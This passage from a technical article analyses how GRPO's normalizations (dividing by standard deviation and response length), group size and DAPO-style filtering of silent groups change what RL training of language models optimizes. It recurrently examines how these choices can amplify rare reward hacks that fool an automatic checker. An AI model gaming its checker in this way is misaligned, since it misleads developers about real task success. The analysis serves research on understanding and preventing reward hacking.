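$$\mathbb{E}\big[A\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,\big|\, s\big] = b_s \nabla_\theta p + a_s \nabla_\theta (1-p) = (b_s - a_s)\, \nabla_\theta p.$$

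The siblings are independent of the response, so $s$ follows a binomial distribution. Averaging over it gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{update}] = h_K'(p)\, \nabla_\theta p, \qquad h_K'(p) = \sum_{s=0}^{K-1} (b_s - a_s) \binom{K-1}{s} p^s (1-p)^{K-1-s}.$$

By the chain rule, this is the gradient of $h_K(p)$. The advantage doesn't have to be linear in the reward, because any function of a binary reward is determined by its values at 0 and 1.

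With the leave-one-out baseline, $b_s - a_s$ is 1 for every $s$, so $h_K(p) = p$. With the group mean it is $(K-1)/K$. Both agree with the earlier proof. For original GRPO, ignoring the small constant in the denominator,

$$b_s - a_s = \sqrt{\frac{K-1-s}{s+1}} + \sqrt{\frac{s}{K-s}}.$$

In groups of two this is also 1 for every $s$, so dividing by the standard deviation leaves the expected gradient of $p$ intact when rewards are 0 or 1. In larger groups it does not. As $K$ grows, the group's standard deviation approaches $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, and the gap between the two advantages approaches

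$$\frac{1-p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} - \frac{-p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}.$$

This is the derivative of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$, so GRPO with large groups performs gradient ascent on that function. Thrampoulidis and colleagues had already reached the same objective. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) proves it separately and states that it describes an idealized version of the method, since finite groups add noise and sometimes provide no learning signal because all their rewards are equal.

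Other weightings optimize other functions of $p$. Davis and Recht show that averaging the scores of only the accepted responses, a form of rejection sampling, gives an objective that approaches $\log p$. Dividing by the variance instead of the standard deviation gives an objective close to the log odds.

| Weighting, large groups | $h(p)$ | Multiplier at $p = 0.01$ | at $p = 0.5$ | at $p = 0.99$ |
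|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain reward or centred-only | $p$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Divide by standard deviation | $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ | 10.05 | 2 | 10.05 |
| Average over accepted responses | $\log p$ | 100 | 2 | 1.01 |
| Divide by variance | $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ | 101 | 4 | 101 |

The multiplier is the factor by which the weighting scales a prompt's gradient $\nabla_\theta p$. It depends on group size. With eight responses, GRPO's multiplier at $p = 0.01$ is only about 2.6.

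### Which prompts gain weight

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* calls this reweighting a question-level difficulty bias, because prompts that the model nearly always fails or nearly always solves count for more than they would without the division. That doesn't mean they dominate training. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, derive the update for a single group with 0/1 rewards. Let $\bar s_+$ be the mean score of the correct responses, $\bar s_-$ that of the wrong ones, and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the rewards. Then

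$$\text{GRPO: } \sigma\,(\bar s_+ - \bar s_-), \qquad \text{Dr. GRPO: } \sigma^2\,(\bar s_+ - \bar s_-).$$

Since $\sigma$ is at most one half, dividing by it makes every update larger, and the smallest updates grow by the largest factor. If a single logit controls $p$, the expected update in large groups is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ with the division and $p(1-p)$ without it. These are 0.5 and 0.25 at $p = 0.5$, and 0.0995 and 0.0099 at $p = 0.01$. An evenly split prompt still produces the largest update under GRPO, but that update is about 5 times the one at $p = 0.01$, compared with about 25 times without the division.

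Bay and Yearick estimated the effect on Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with measured solve rates. The division raised extreme prompts' share of the gradient from 13.9% to 24.7%. They also simulated training on 6,000 prompts, each reduced to one logit. GRPO improved on the hardest prompts, while Dr. GRPO stalled on them. Prompts modeled this way don't compete for parameters, so the simulation shows a difference in speed, not in where training would eventually end.

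### When the optimum stays put

For a single prompt, $h$ increases with $p$, so both rank policies in the same order. The expected update keeps its direction because it is only multiplied by a positive number. If the steps are small enough, training follows the same path through parameter space at a different speed.

The checker gives a correct answer and an accepted hack the same reward, so dividing by the group's standard deviation gives them the same advantage when they have the same siblings. In the analysis by Moya and colleagues, the share of hacks among accepted responses depends on the path the policy takes. For a single prompt, moving along that path faster or slower doesn't change the share of hacks at any given acceptance rate.

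A model with unlimited capacity can reach $p = 1$ on every prompt, and that policy is optimal for every increasing $h$. Davis and Recht compare choosing $h$ to choosing between two standard classification losses, which have the same minimizers if the classes are perfectly separable. They see no reason to prefer any $h$ to plain $p$, and they find it hard to predict how the choice affects results in practice, when one model with limited capacity must handle all the prompts.

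A small example shows how the optimum can move. Suppose a model has two methods of solving problems, and one parameter sets how often it uses each, regardless of the prompt.

| | Easier prompt | Harder prompt | Mean success | Sum of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always method 1 | 50% | 1% | 25.5% | 1.77 |
| Always method 2 | 40% | 10% | 25.0% | 2.01 |

Expected reward is highest if the model always uses method 1, but the arcsine objective is highest if it always uses method 2. So GRPO with large groups would settle on method 2, which has slightly lower expected reward. A model that could tell the two prompts apart would maximize both objectives by using method 1 on one prompt and method 2 on the other.

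The same reweighting could encourage hacking across prompts. Suppose the few accepted responses on the hardest prompts are mostly hacks, while those on moderate prompts are mostly honest. Dividing by the standard deviation then gives more weight to the prompts where accepted responses are least likely to be honest. If the parameters that produce hacks on hard prompts also produce them elsewhere, hacking could spread further than it would if the method only subtracted the mean.

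### Graded rewards

When rewards can take many values, a similar argument holds in large groups. The group's mean and standard deviation settle at the values for the whole policy, so each response's advantage becomes

$$\frac{r(x,y) - J}{\sigma(x)},$$

where $\sigma(x)$ is the same for every response to that prompt. Dividing all the advantages by one positive number can't turn a below-average response into an above-average one or change the order of any two. In the toy case with honest, poor and hacked responses, $\sigma$ is 0.202, and the division multiplies all three logit gradients by about 4.9. The hack's share of the update stays the same.

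With 0/1 rewards, an objective $h(p)$ exists because $\sigma$ depends on the policy only through $p$. When rewards are graded, two policies can have the same expected reward but different spreads, so the expected update is generally not the gradient of any function of $J$. On one prompt, a small enough expected step still raises $J$ wherever the gradient of $J$ isn't zero.

Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to prompts whose rewards barely differ. This is how it magnified the small bonus for brevity among wrong answers in the *EFRame* example. If rewards depend on the group, the division can also interact with the externality. Gao and colleagues calculated that it moves the fixed point of their diversity bonus by up to 0.19, and that the shift varies irregularly with $K$.

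### With a penalty for leaving the reference model

GRPO's original objective subtracts a penalty, weighted by a coefficient $\beta$, for drifting from a reference model, usually the model before reinforcement learning. The penalty is based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. Scaling the reward part of the update changes its weight relative to the penalty, so the optimum can move even for a single prompt and a model with unlimited capacity.

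*What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* works out the stationary policies, at which the expected update is zero. In large groups, every response that the policy still produces satisfies

$$\Big(1 - \frac{r(y) - J}{\beta\, \sigma}\Big)\, \pi(y) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y).$$

Dividing by the standard deviation $\sigma$ has the same effect as changing the penalty coefficient from $\beta$ to $\beta\sigma$. As the policy concentrates on one answer, $\sigma$ falls, so the penalty weakens just when the policy has moved far from the reference.

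With only two possible answers, the gap between their rewards cancels out of the equation, because $\sigma$ is proportional to it. The better answer ends up with a probability of at least $1/(1+\beta^2)$, however small the gap. This lower bound is 99.8% for $\beta = 0.04$, which the paper gives as the default in a widely used training library.

Suppose the reference model gives one of the two answers 1% of the time and the reward is slightly higher for that answer. The table shows the answer's final probability with $\beta = 0.04$.

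| Reward gap | Standard RLHF objective | GRPO's penalty, no division | GRPO's penalty, with division |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 1.6% | 2.0% | 99.8% |
| 0.1 | 11% | 61% | 99.8% |
| 1 | 100% | 96% | 99.8% |

The first two columns of probabilities differ because GRPO's penalty has a different gradient from the standard RLHF penalty. The policy that maximizes the standard RLHF objective is the reference policy with each response's probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescaled. At a stationary policy, GRPO's penalty behaves like the KL divergence with its two distributions swapped, which leads to the equation above.

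The last column shows the effect of the division, which matters for reward hacking because a gap of 0.02 could easily be an error in a reward model. Without the division, the penalty keeps the policy near the reference unless the difference in reward is large, but dividing allows a tiny, consistent error to move the policy away.

The example is extreme because the two answers are the only source of variation in reward. If the final policy's rewards still varied for other reasons, $\sigma$ would be larger and the penalty would restrain the policy more effectively. A run with small groups might also rarely sample the 1% answer. Many runs with automatic checkers drop the penalty, so this mechanism is absent from them.

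### When the outcome is random

Dividing by the standard deviation can also move the optimum when the reward depends on chance. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, trained models to forecast whether events would happen. The model states a probability, and its reward is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. A forecaster earns the highest expected reward by stating the true probability.

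All the responses in a group are scored against the same observed outcome, so the program divides by one standard deviation if the event happened and by another if it didn't. The division therefore no longer scales each prompt by a single factor.

The bias is easiest to see when the forecasts in a group lie close together. Suppose an event has a true probability of 70% and the model's forecasts cluster around 90%. Raising the forecast increases the reward at a rate of 1/0.9, or about 1.1, if the event happens, and lowers it at a rate of 1/0.1, or 10, if it doesn't. The average rate is 0.7 × 1.1 − 0.3 × 10, or about −2.2, so training without the division lowers the forecasts.

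Over a narrow range, reward is nearly a straight line in the forecast, so dividing by the group's standard deviation removes the slope and keeps only its sign. A forecast that lies $z$ standard deviations above the group's mean gets an advantage of about $+z$ if the event happens and $-z$ if it doesn't. If the event has a 70% chance of happening, the average advantage is $0.7z - 0.3z = 0.4z$, which is positive for the highest forecasts. The same calculation applies when the group's forecasts are around 95% or 99%, so training keeps pushing them upward. If the event's true probability is below one half, training pushes toward the lowest forecast available.

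Bereket and Leskovec's experiments show this pattern. The first used simulated questions in 20 categories, each with its own true probability, and a minimal model that picks one of 99 forecasts. GRPO converged to a forecast of 1% or 99% in every category. The second trained Qwen3-4B to predict whether suppressing a gene would strongly affect a cell, using groups of four responses and rewards based on data from a real experiment.

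The table gives each method's calibration error, the average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. It also gives the AUROC, the chance that a random positive case gets a higher forecast than a random negative one.

| Method | Calibration error, simulated | AUROC, simulated | Calibration error, genes | AUROC, genes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.75 | 0.292 | 0.69 |
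| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.82 | 0.036 | 0.72 |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.82 | 0.040 | 0.72 |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.82 | 0.038 | 0.72 |

GRPO without the division still subtracts the group mean and PPO doesn't, yet their forecasts are about equally well calibrated. So the miscalibration comes from the division, not from the relative baseline. Bereket and Leskovec also varied clipping and the number of updates per batch in the simulation, and the results barely changed.

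All four methods were about equally accurate at putting forecasts on the right side of 50%, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed the problem.

The overconfident model doesn't earn more proxy reward, so the result isn't reward hacking in the sense used here. In the gene experiment, GRPO's reward on validation questions began to fall early in training, so GRPO was optimizing something other than expected reward.

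Bereket and Leskovec tested only the logarithmic reward in training. They calculated a similar bias for the negative squared error, another common rule, and expect it for related rules too. The narrow-group argument supports this expectation because it depends only on a higher forecast earning more if the event happens and less if it doesn't.

### Dividing by response length

The log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens. Original GRPO divides that sum by the number of tokens, $|y|$, so the weight on a response's score becomes $A/|y|$. If two wrong answers both have an advantage of −1, each token gets a weight of −0.01 in a 100-token answer and −0.001 in a 1,000-token answer. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* points out that training therefore penalizes long wrong answers less than short ones and reinforces short correct answers more than long ones.

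Here subtracting a baseline does affect the expected update. With a leave-one-out baseline, whose average is $J$, the update averages

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{r - J}{|y|}\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\Big] = \nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{r}{|y|}\Big] - J\, \nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{|y|}\Big].$$

The baseline's term pushes toward longer responses unless all responses have the same length, in which case it vanishes. Without a baseline, a wrong answer with reward 0 has no weight at any length, so the preference for long wrong answers comes from combining the subtraction of the baseline with the division by length. Any positive baseline would have this effect, whether it is a group average or a critic's prediction.

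Dividing by response length can reverse the direction of training for a particular response, unlike dividing by the standard deviation. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, each with its own logit.

| Response | Probability | Tokens | Gradient without length division | Gradient with it (× 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.10 | 1,000 | +0.090 | +0.114 |
| Short, wrong | 0.60 | 200 | −0.060 | −0.156 |
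| Long, wrong | 0.30 | 1,000 | −0.030 | +0.042 |

The long wrong answer has a below-average reward, yet the expected update raises its logit. This happens because the short wrong answer has a large weight and loses probability so fast that both other answers gain. A policy that is always correct would still be stationary, because all its advantages are zero. But if the model can't reach that policy, it may keep shifting toward longer wrong answers for a long time.

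*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* reports this effect in experiments that trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on mathematics problems with 0/1 rewards. Under GRPO, responses kept getting longer even after the reward had begun to level off. They grew less under Dr. GRPO, and wrong answers on test benchmarks were substantially shorter. The paper argues that dividing by length causes part of the growth that researchers had often taken as a sign that a model was learning to reason more deeply.

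Dr. GRPO removes both divisions at once, so this comparison can't separate their effects. Judging from the algebra, length division is probably the main cause, since it treats long and short answers differently. The paper also found division by length in five open-source implementations of PPO, some of them older than GRPO. It suggests that programmers may have carried the practice over from pretraining, where every sequence has the same length and dividing by it does no harm. The fix is to divide by a constant instead, such as the maximum response length.

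Long wrong answers don't earn any extra reward, so this isn't reward hacking either.

### Openings that every response shares

Responses to one prompt often begin with the same words. *On the Hidden Objective Biases of Group-based Reinforcement Learning* (Fontana, Simoni and colleagues, 2026) examines how these shared tokens are updated. Each shared token has the same score in every response, so the update multiplies that score by the sum of the weights of the responses that share it. If all $K$ responses share the opening and the advantages are centred-only, the weights sum to zero and the opening gets no update.

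Dividing by length breaks the cancellation. Suppose a group has two responses with the same opening, a correct one of 100 tokens and a wrong one of 300, with advantages of +0.5 and −0.5. The weights on the shared opening sum to 0.5/100 − 0.5/300, or about +0.0033, so training reinforces it. If the lengths were swapped, the sum would be about −0.0033, and training would discourage it. Because both responses share the opening, they give no evidence about whether another would have been better.

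If the model almost always starts the same way, the unwanted update is close to zero because the score of each opening token is close to zero. The update should be larger when the model could plausibly have started differently but every sampled response happened to start the same way.

### What the optimizer absorbs

Most of these training runs use AdamW, an optimizer that keeps running averages of each parameter's gradient and squared gradient. To compute each update, it divides the first average by the square root of the second. Fontana and colleagues prove that multiplying every reward by the same positive number leaves the course of training unchanged under AdamW, because both the numerator and the denominator are multiplied by that number and it cancels.

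They give two exceptions. A KL penalty doesn't grow with the rewards, so scaling the rewards changes the balance between the penalty and the rewards. AdamW also adds a small constant to its denominator, so the scale of the gradients matters when they are small enough to be comparable with that constant. The constant is usually $10^{-8}$, but some reinforcement learning code uses $10^{-5}$, and papers often don't report the value.

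AdamW can therefore cancel the part of GRPO's division that makes all updates larger, but not the differences between prompts. When a batch contains one prompt with a multiplier of 2 and another with a multiplier of 10, the optimizer receives only the combined gradient, in which the second prompt's weight relative to the first is already five times larger. For the same reason, it can't undo the separate factors for two outcomes of a forecast, or for short and long responses.

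Any remaining effect on accuracy may be small in a short run. Hou (2026), in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, trained a one-billion-parameter model on school mathematics for 80 steps, using groups of eight responses. One variant removed only the division by length, another (Dr. GRPO) also removed the division by standard deviation, and two more changed the weighting in other ways. The four variants scored between 49.7% and 53.7%, averaged over two runs each. Dr. GRPO's two runs reached 52.9% and 54.4%, compared with 52.6% for a standard run. These differences are close to the variation between repeated runs, so the experiment can't establish a ranking.

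Hou also trained with a checker that reversed a random 10% of its verdicts, and the model's improvement was 91% and 106% of the usual amount in the two runs. Reversing a share $\varepsilon$ of verdicts turns the expected reward $r$ into $(1-2\varepsilon)\,r + \varepsilon$. Hou argues that dividing by the standard deviation, together with the optimizer, removes this change exactly.

That overstates what the division does. The individual rewards are still 0 or 1, so their standard deviation doesn't shrink by the factor $1-2\varepsilon$, and for a prompt with $p = 0.5$ it doesn't shrink at all. In large groups, a 10% error rate lowers GRPO's multiplier from 2 to 1.6 at $p = 0.5$, and from about 10 to 2.6 at $p = 0.01$. AdamW can compensate for a reduction common to all prompts, which may explain why the runs lost so little. The errors also remove most of the extra weight the division gives hard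 prompts.

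## Finite groups, discarded groups and group size

When a method divides by the group's standard deviation, group size affects how much each prompt counts. If the method only subtracts a baseline, group size just changes how noisy the update is and, when the baseline is the group mean, scales the expected update by a constant factor.

### How often a group contains a rare hack

The expected gradient on the toy hack's logit is 0.0055 for both groups of eight and groups of 64. The hack has a probability of 0.01, so it appears in 7.7% of the smaller groups and 47% of the larger ones. But the update averages over the group, so each hack has a weight of 1/8 in a group of eight and 1/64 in a group of 64. At either size, the expected total weight on hacks is 0.01 and their leave-one-out advantage averages 0.552. Multiplying the two gives the expected gradient.

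A fair comparison of group sizes keeps the total number of responses fixed. If a run samples 512 responses to this prompt, about five will be hacks whether they are split into 64 groups of eight or eight groups of 64. If a developer raises the group size from eight to 64 but keeps the same number of groups, the run samples eight times as many hacks per step. The model might then learn the hack in fewer steps just because the run samples more responses.

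There is a neat way to see why the expected update doesn't depend on $K$. Write $u_i$ for the score of response $i$. The RLOO update is then an average over all pairs of responses in the group:

$$\frac{1}{K} \sum_{i=1}^{K} A_i^{\text{RLOO}}\, u_i = \binom{K}{2}^{-1} \sum_{i<j} \tfrac{1}{2}\,(r_i - r_j)(u_i - u_j).$$

Each term in the sum is the update that the pair would have produced as a group of two. A larger group averages more of these terms, and each has the same expected value.

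Statisticians call an average of this kind a U-statistic. Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization*, show that GRPO's gradient is a U-statistic and use this to derive its mean squared error. They find that GRPO becomes equivalent in the limit to an algorithm that has access to the true value of its current policy. They also derive what they describe as a universal scaling law for the best group size.

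In the earlier example, where the correct answer has a probability of 0.3 and the gradient is 0.21, the benefit of larger groups levels off fairly quickly. With 64 responses in total, the standard deviation of the leave-one-out update is 0.044 for 32 groups of two, 0.027 for eight groups of eight and 0.023 for one group of 64. Using the exact expected reward as the baseline would also give about 0.023. Once groups reach about eight responses, a developer with a fixed budget may do better to add prompts than to enlarge the groups.

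### With normalization, larger groups favor rare successes

Group size matters more once the program divides by the standard deviation. If one response in a group of $K$ earns 1 and the rest earn 0, the first response's advantage is $\sqrt{K-1}$, which is 2.65 in a group of eight and 7.94 in a group of 64. Each response has a smaller share of the average in the larger group, but that no longer fully cancels the effect of group size.

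The table shows how much GRPO multiplies the gradient of a prompt's success rate $p$ when rewards are 0 or 1. Davis and Recht's formula gives the exact average.

| Group size | $p = 0.01$ | $p = 0.5$ | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| 8 | 2.61 | 1.86 | 1.4 |
| 64 | 6.74 | 1.98 | 3.4 |
| Very large | 10.05 | 2.00 | 5.0 |

If the model can't solve a prompt honestly but 1% of its responses fool the checker, increasing the group size from eight to 64 makes the expected push toward those hacks 2.6 times as large per sampled response. For prompts with a 50% success rate, the push toward successful responses grows by only 7%. Under GRPO, larger groups therefore shift training toward prompts where few responses pass, and they do so equally whether those responses are hacks or honest solutions.

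Bay and Yearick turn the same dependence into a rule for choosing $K$. They average their formula for a single group's update over all possible groups. The size of the result is a fraction of its large-group value, and they call this fraction the fidelity:

$$\varphi(K, p) \approx 1 - \frac{1}{8Kp(1-p)}.$$

A group needs about $1/(8\varepsilon p(1-p))$ responses to bring fidelity within $\varepsilon$ of one. The exact number needed for 95% fidelity is 11 when $p$ is 0.5 and 69 when $p$ is 0.05. A group of eight reaches 93% fidelity in the first case and 54% in the second.

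Fidelity here means closeness to the gradient of the arcsine objective, so the rule is useful only to a developer who wants that objective. The leave-one-out update is already correct on average in groups of two. Small groups keep GRPO closer to optimizing plain expected reward. In Bay and Yearick's simulation with groups of eight, prompts with success rates below 10% or above 90% accounted for 17.0% of GRPO's gradient and 14.3% of Dr. GRPO's. This difference is much smaller than the one they calculated for very large groups.

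*SocialRL* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains models to pursue social goals in dialogue. It proves a related theorem about GRPO in conversations of several turns to explain why it uses PPO instead. For a fixed prompt, GRPO's expected update multiplied by the true standard deviation of the rewards differs from the policy gradient by a term that shrinks in proportion to $1/K$.

They add that the learning rate can absorb the standard deviation, but this is true only for a single prompt. A $1/K$ rate also gives little information about small groups on hard prompts. For $p = 0.01$ and groups of eight, Bay and Yearick's approximation gives a fidelity of −0.58, but the exact value is 0.26.

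The group mean is more complicated in *SocialRL*, where a conversation earns a reward at every turn. In the version of GRPO that the theorem covers, the program subtracts one average taken over all turns of all conversations in the group. With two turns, no discounting of later rewards and no division, the algebra in the proof implies that including a conversation's own rewards in the average shrinks the first turn's expected gradient by a fraction $1/K$ and the second turn's by $1/(2K)$, where $K$ is the number of conversations in the group. In groups of eight, the two gradients are multiplied by 7/8 and 15/16, so the direction of the update changes slightly. Leaving each conversation out of its own average removes the effect.

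### Groups of two keep only the order of the rewards

At the other extreme, a group of two, normalization reduces the advantages to +1 and −1. In the toy case, a response's expected advantage is the probability that the other response is worse minus the probability that it is better.

| Response | Expected advantage | Gradient on its logit | Gradient with centring only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | +0.38 | +0.228 | +0.0912 |
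| Poor | −0.61 | −0.238 | −0.0967 |
| Hack | +0.99 | +0.0099 | +0.0055 |

Normalization makes every response's gradient larger, but the hack's grows least. It is 0.043 times the honest response's gradient, compared with 0.061 times under centring. The hack scores 0.8 above the poor response and 0.4 above the honest one, which scores 0.4 above the poor one. Normalization gives all three differences equal weight, so it doesn't always favor outliers.

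It can also do the opposite. If the checker gave the hack 0.61, just above the honest response, the hack's relative gradient under centring would fall to 0.018. With normalized pairs it would stay at 0.043, because the order of the two scores would be the same.

*What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* points out that when each group has two responses, the reward part of GRPO's objective matches that of Nash learning from human feedback, a method that trains a policy to win comparisons against an opponent. This is a win rate of the kind discussed earlier, with the other response in the group as the opponent. The paper's formula allows random rewards, and with those the optimum can move even when there is only one prompt.

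Suppose response A always earns 0.1, while B earns 1 with probability 0.2 and otherwise 0. B has twice the expected reward, but A scores higher in 80% of comparisons between them. GRPO with groups of two therefore trains the model to always choose A. In very large groups, one response's reward hardly affects the standard deviation, so training favors B. Here $K$ changes what the method optimizes, unlike the changes in noise discussed above. This effect requires random rewards, such as those from an inconsistent grader or an unpredictable environment.

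With fixed 0/1 rewards, GRPO and RLOO compute identical advantages in groups of two. This helps interpret a surprising result from *It Takes Two*, as reported in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), that GRPO with groups of two matched or beat GRPO with groups of 16 on most reasoning benchmarks. According to the guide, GRPO works mainly by contrasting better and worse responses, and larger groups dilute that contrast with redundant pairs.

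The dilution explanation doesn't fit the algebra for centred advantages, where averaging over more pairs reduces noise. In the example with $p = 0.3$, groups of 16 have about a third of the variance of groups of two for the same total number of responses. A simpler explanation may be that groups of two cover eight times as many prompts as groups of 16 for the same number of responses. Groups of two also avoid the extra weight on very easy and very hard prompts.

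### Silent groups

When all the rewards in a group are equal, every centred advantage is zero and the group is silent. With independent responses and 0/1 rewards, this happens with probability

$$p^K + (1-p)^K.$$

Bay and Yearick applied the formula to the solve rates in Big-Math, which come from 64 attempts per problem by Llama-3.1-8B. They estimate that 59% of groups of four, 44% of groups of eight and 17% of groups of 64 would be silent. When they instead drew groups of eight from the recorded attempts, 43% were silent.

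They call 11.2% of the problems "silent" at every group size because the model solved them in all 64 attempts or in none. This claim is too strong for some of these problems. A problem with a true success rate of 1% has a 53% chance of producing 64 failures in a row, but a large enough group would almost certainly contain a success.

Silent groups waste computation, but they don't bias the centred update. In the earlier enumeration with groups of two, 58% of the groups were silent and contributed zero, but the average over silent and mixed groups was still unbiased.

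### The claim that group-relative advantages are biased

This also explains the apparent conflict between the proof and the title of *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026). The paper compares a response's group-mean advantage with its true advantage, $r - p$. Its main theorem considers 0/1 rewards and only groups that are not silent. In those groups, the group-mean advantage is too low on average when $p$ is below one half, correct when $p$ equals one half, and too high when $p$ is above it.

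The proof is short. The computed advantage differs from the true one by $p - \bar r$, so everything depends on the group mean. Removing the silent groups changes its average to

$$\mathbb{E}[\bar r \mid \text{not silent}] = \frac{p - p^K}{1 - p^K - (1-p)^K}.$$

On a hard prompt, most silent groups contain only wrong answers, so removing them raises the average group mean. With $p = 0.1$ and groups of eight, the average rises from 0.1 to 0.176. When $p$ is below $1/K$, every remaining group's mean is higher than $p$, because each of these groups contains at least one success and so has a mean of at least $1/K$.

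Yang and colleagues also prove that correct responses to hard prompts get too small an advantage on average, and that wrong responses to easy prompts get too small a penalty. They conclude that the model learns too little from hard prompts and exploits easy ones too much. This conclusion doesn't follow from the theorem, and the numbers for $p = 0.1$ and $K = 8$ show why.

| Response | True advantage | Average in non-silent groups | Chance its group is non-silent | Average over all groups |
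|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | +0.900 | +0.788 | almost 100% | +0.788 |
| Wrong | −0.100 | −0.168 | 52% | −0.088 |

The last column is 7/8 of the true advantage in both rows, which is the usual $(K-1)/K$ factor for a group-mean baseline. Wrong responses get too large a penalty when their group isn't silent and none when it is, and these two errors cancel except for the factor of 7/8. The same factor causes almost all of the shortfall for correct responses. With a leave-one-out baseline, their average in non-silent groups would be 0.900.

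Leaving silent groups out of the average can't turn the expected update for a prompt either. Those groups contribute zero, so

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{update} \mid \text{not silent}] = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\text{update}]}{1 - p^K - (1-p)^K}.$$

In the example, this is 1.76 times the unconditional update, in the same direction. Yang and colleagues agree that the advantage has no average error when silent groups are included, and they say their theorem doesn't contradict this. So the theorem is correct and compatible with the unbiased gradient.

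Their remedy keeps a running estimate of the model's capability and gives more weight to prompts that look hard relative to it. They report that this improves GRPO and two of its variants on five mathematics benchmarks. The improvement may well be real, but it supports giving more weight to hard prompts and doesn't show that the original gradient pointed the wrong way. Reweighting prompts also moves a centred-only method away from optimising expected reward.

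### Replacing silent groups

Some methods discard silent groups and sample replacements. The best known is DAPO, which researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University introduced in *DAPO* (2025). It samples 16 answers per prompt, discards groups whose answers are all right or all wrong, and draws more prompts until it has a full batch of mixed groups. The paper calls this dynamic sampling. As a model improves, more of its groups become all correct, so without replacements the useful part of each batch shrinks and the gradient gets noisier.

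Discarding groups appears to clearly violate the fourth premise, that no group is dropped or reweighted. Whether this matters depends on how the program replaces the discarded groups.

*Prompts Live on an Arc* (2026) analyzes replacing silent groups with groups from freshly drawn prompts, as DAPO's published algorithm does. A silent group adds zero to the total update, so dropping it doesn't change the total, but the algorithm then draws more groups before each step. By Wald's identity, a standard result on sums with a random number of terms, the expected total is the expected number of draws times the average update per draw. The filter therefore makes the expected step longer without changing its direction.

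If the program instead resamples the same prompt until its group is mixed, every prompt contributes one mixed group per step. That divides each prompt's expected update by its own chance of producing a mixed group, so the premise really fails. Suppose half the prompts have a success rate of 1% and half have a success rate of 50%. With a leave-one-out baseline and groups of eight, each prompt's gradient is multiplied as follows:

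| Sampling rule | $p = 0.01$ | $p = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every group | 1 | 1 |
| Replace silent groups with new prompts | 1.87 | 1.87 |
| Resample the same prompt | 12.9 | 1.01 |

Resampling the same prompt can therefore make rare hacks much more influential, even without dividing by the standard deviation. If the only accepted responses to a prompt are hacks with a total probability of 1%, the program keeps sampling until it finds one and then reinforces it. For small $p$, the multiplier is close to $1/(Kp)$, which is proportional to the derivative of $\log p$. Davis and Recht show that a rejection sampler follows the gradient of $\log p$ exactly if it samples until it has a fixed number of correct answers and averages their scores.

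*Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that DAPO's own rule biases training toward prompts of middling difficulty, since very hard and very easy ones usually produce groups with no learning signal. The rule does bias the batch this way, and in the example above the hard prompts supply only 7% of the kept groups. But each of those groups has an expected update of 12.9 times the prompt's gradient, so the hard prompts keep the same relative influence as without the filter, when their influence per step was already low. *Reinforce-Ada* samples more responses for harder prompts, which gives them a learning signal more often.

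The longer step still matters in practice. If 44% of groups are silent, replacing them multiplies the expected step by about 1.8, and this factor grows as the model masters more prompts. Dynamic sampling therefore acts partly like a rising learning rate, although an optimizer such as AdamW cancels some of the effect. The argument also assumes that a silent group would have contributed nothing to the step. This holds for DAPO, which has no penalty for moving away from the reference model. In a run with such a penalty, discarding a group also discards its penalty term, which usually isn't zero.

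The evidence on whether replacement helps is mixed. When *DAPO* added dynamic sampling as the last of its changes, a 32-billion-parameter model's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 42 to 50. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) found that with groups of eight, accuracy peaked around step 75 and dynamic sampling then held back further improvement. Dynamic sampling also added more than 25% to the time per step. The paper attributes the lack of improvement to the filter removing correct responses and leaving worse ones to compare, but DAPO's rule drops only whole groups, never individual responses from a mixed group. The longer steps or chance could also explain the result.

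The comparisons also depend on whether one counts training steps or sampled responses. *DAPO* reports beating an earlier DeepSeek model in half as many training steps, but a step with dynamic sampling can require far more responses. *Confucius3-Math* (2025), on a model for Chinese school mathematics, observed that filling a batch could take three to nine times as many samples. Many of these samples belonged to mixed groups left over once the batch was full, which the model's developers saved for the next step. In Bay and Yearick's simulation, replacing silent groups gave the fastest progress on the hardest quarter of the prompts but took 3.5 times as much sampling. The extra samples went mainly to very easy and very hard prompts, so the simulation seems closer to resampling the same prompt than to DAPO's published algorithm.

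Filters that discard mixed groups change the objective under either replacement rule. *Prompts Live on an Arc* shows that if the chance of keeping a group depends on how many of its responses succeed, that chance multiplies the group's contribution to the expected update. Suppose a developer distrusts isolated successes and keeps only groups with at least two successes. With groups of eight and centred advantages, a prompt with a 1% success rate loses about 94% of its expected update, while one with a 50% success rate loses less than 2%. This filter would greatly slow the learning of both rare hacks and rare correct solutions.

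## Clipping and the reuse of old samples

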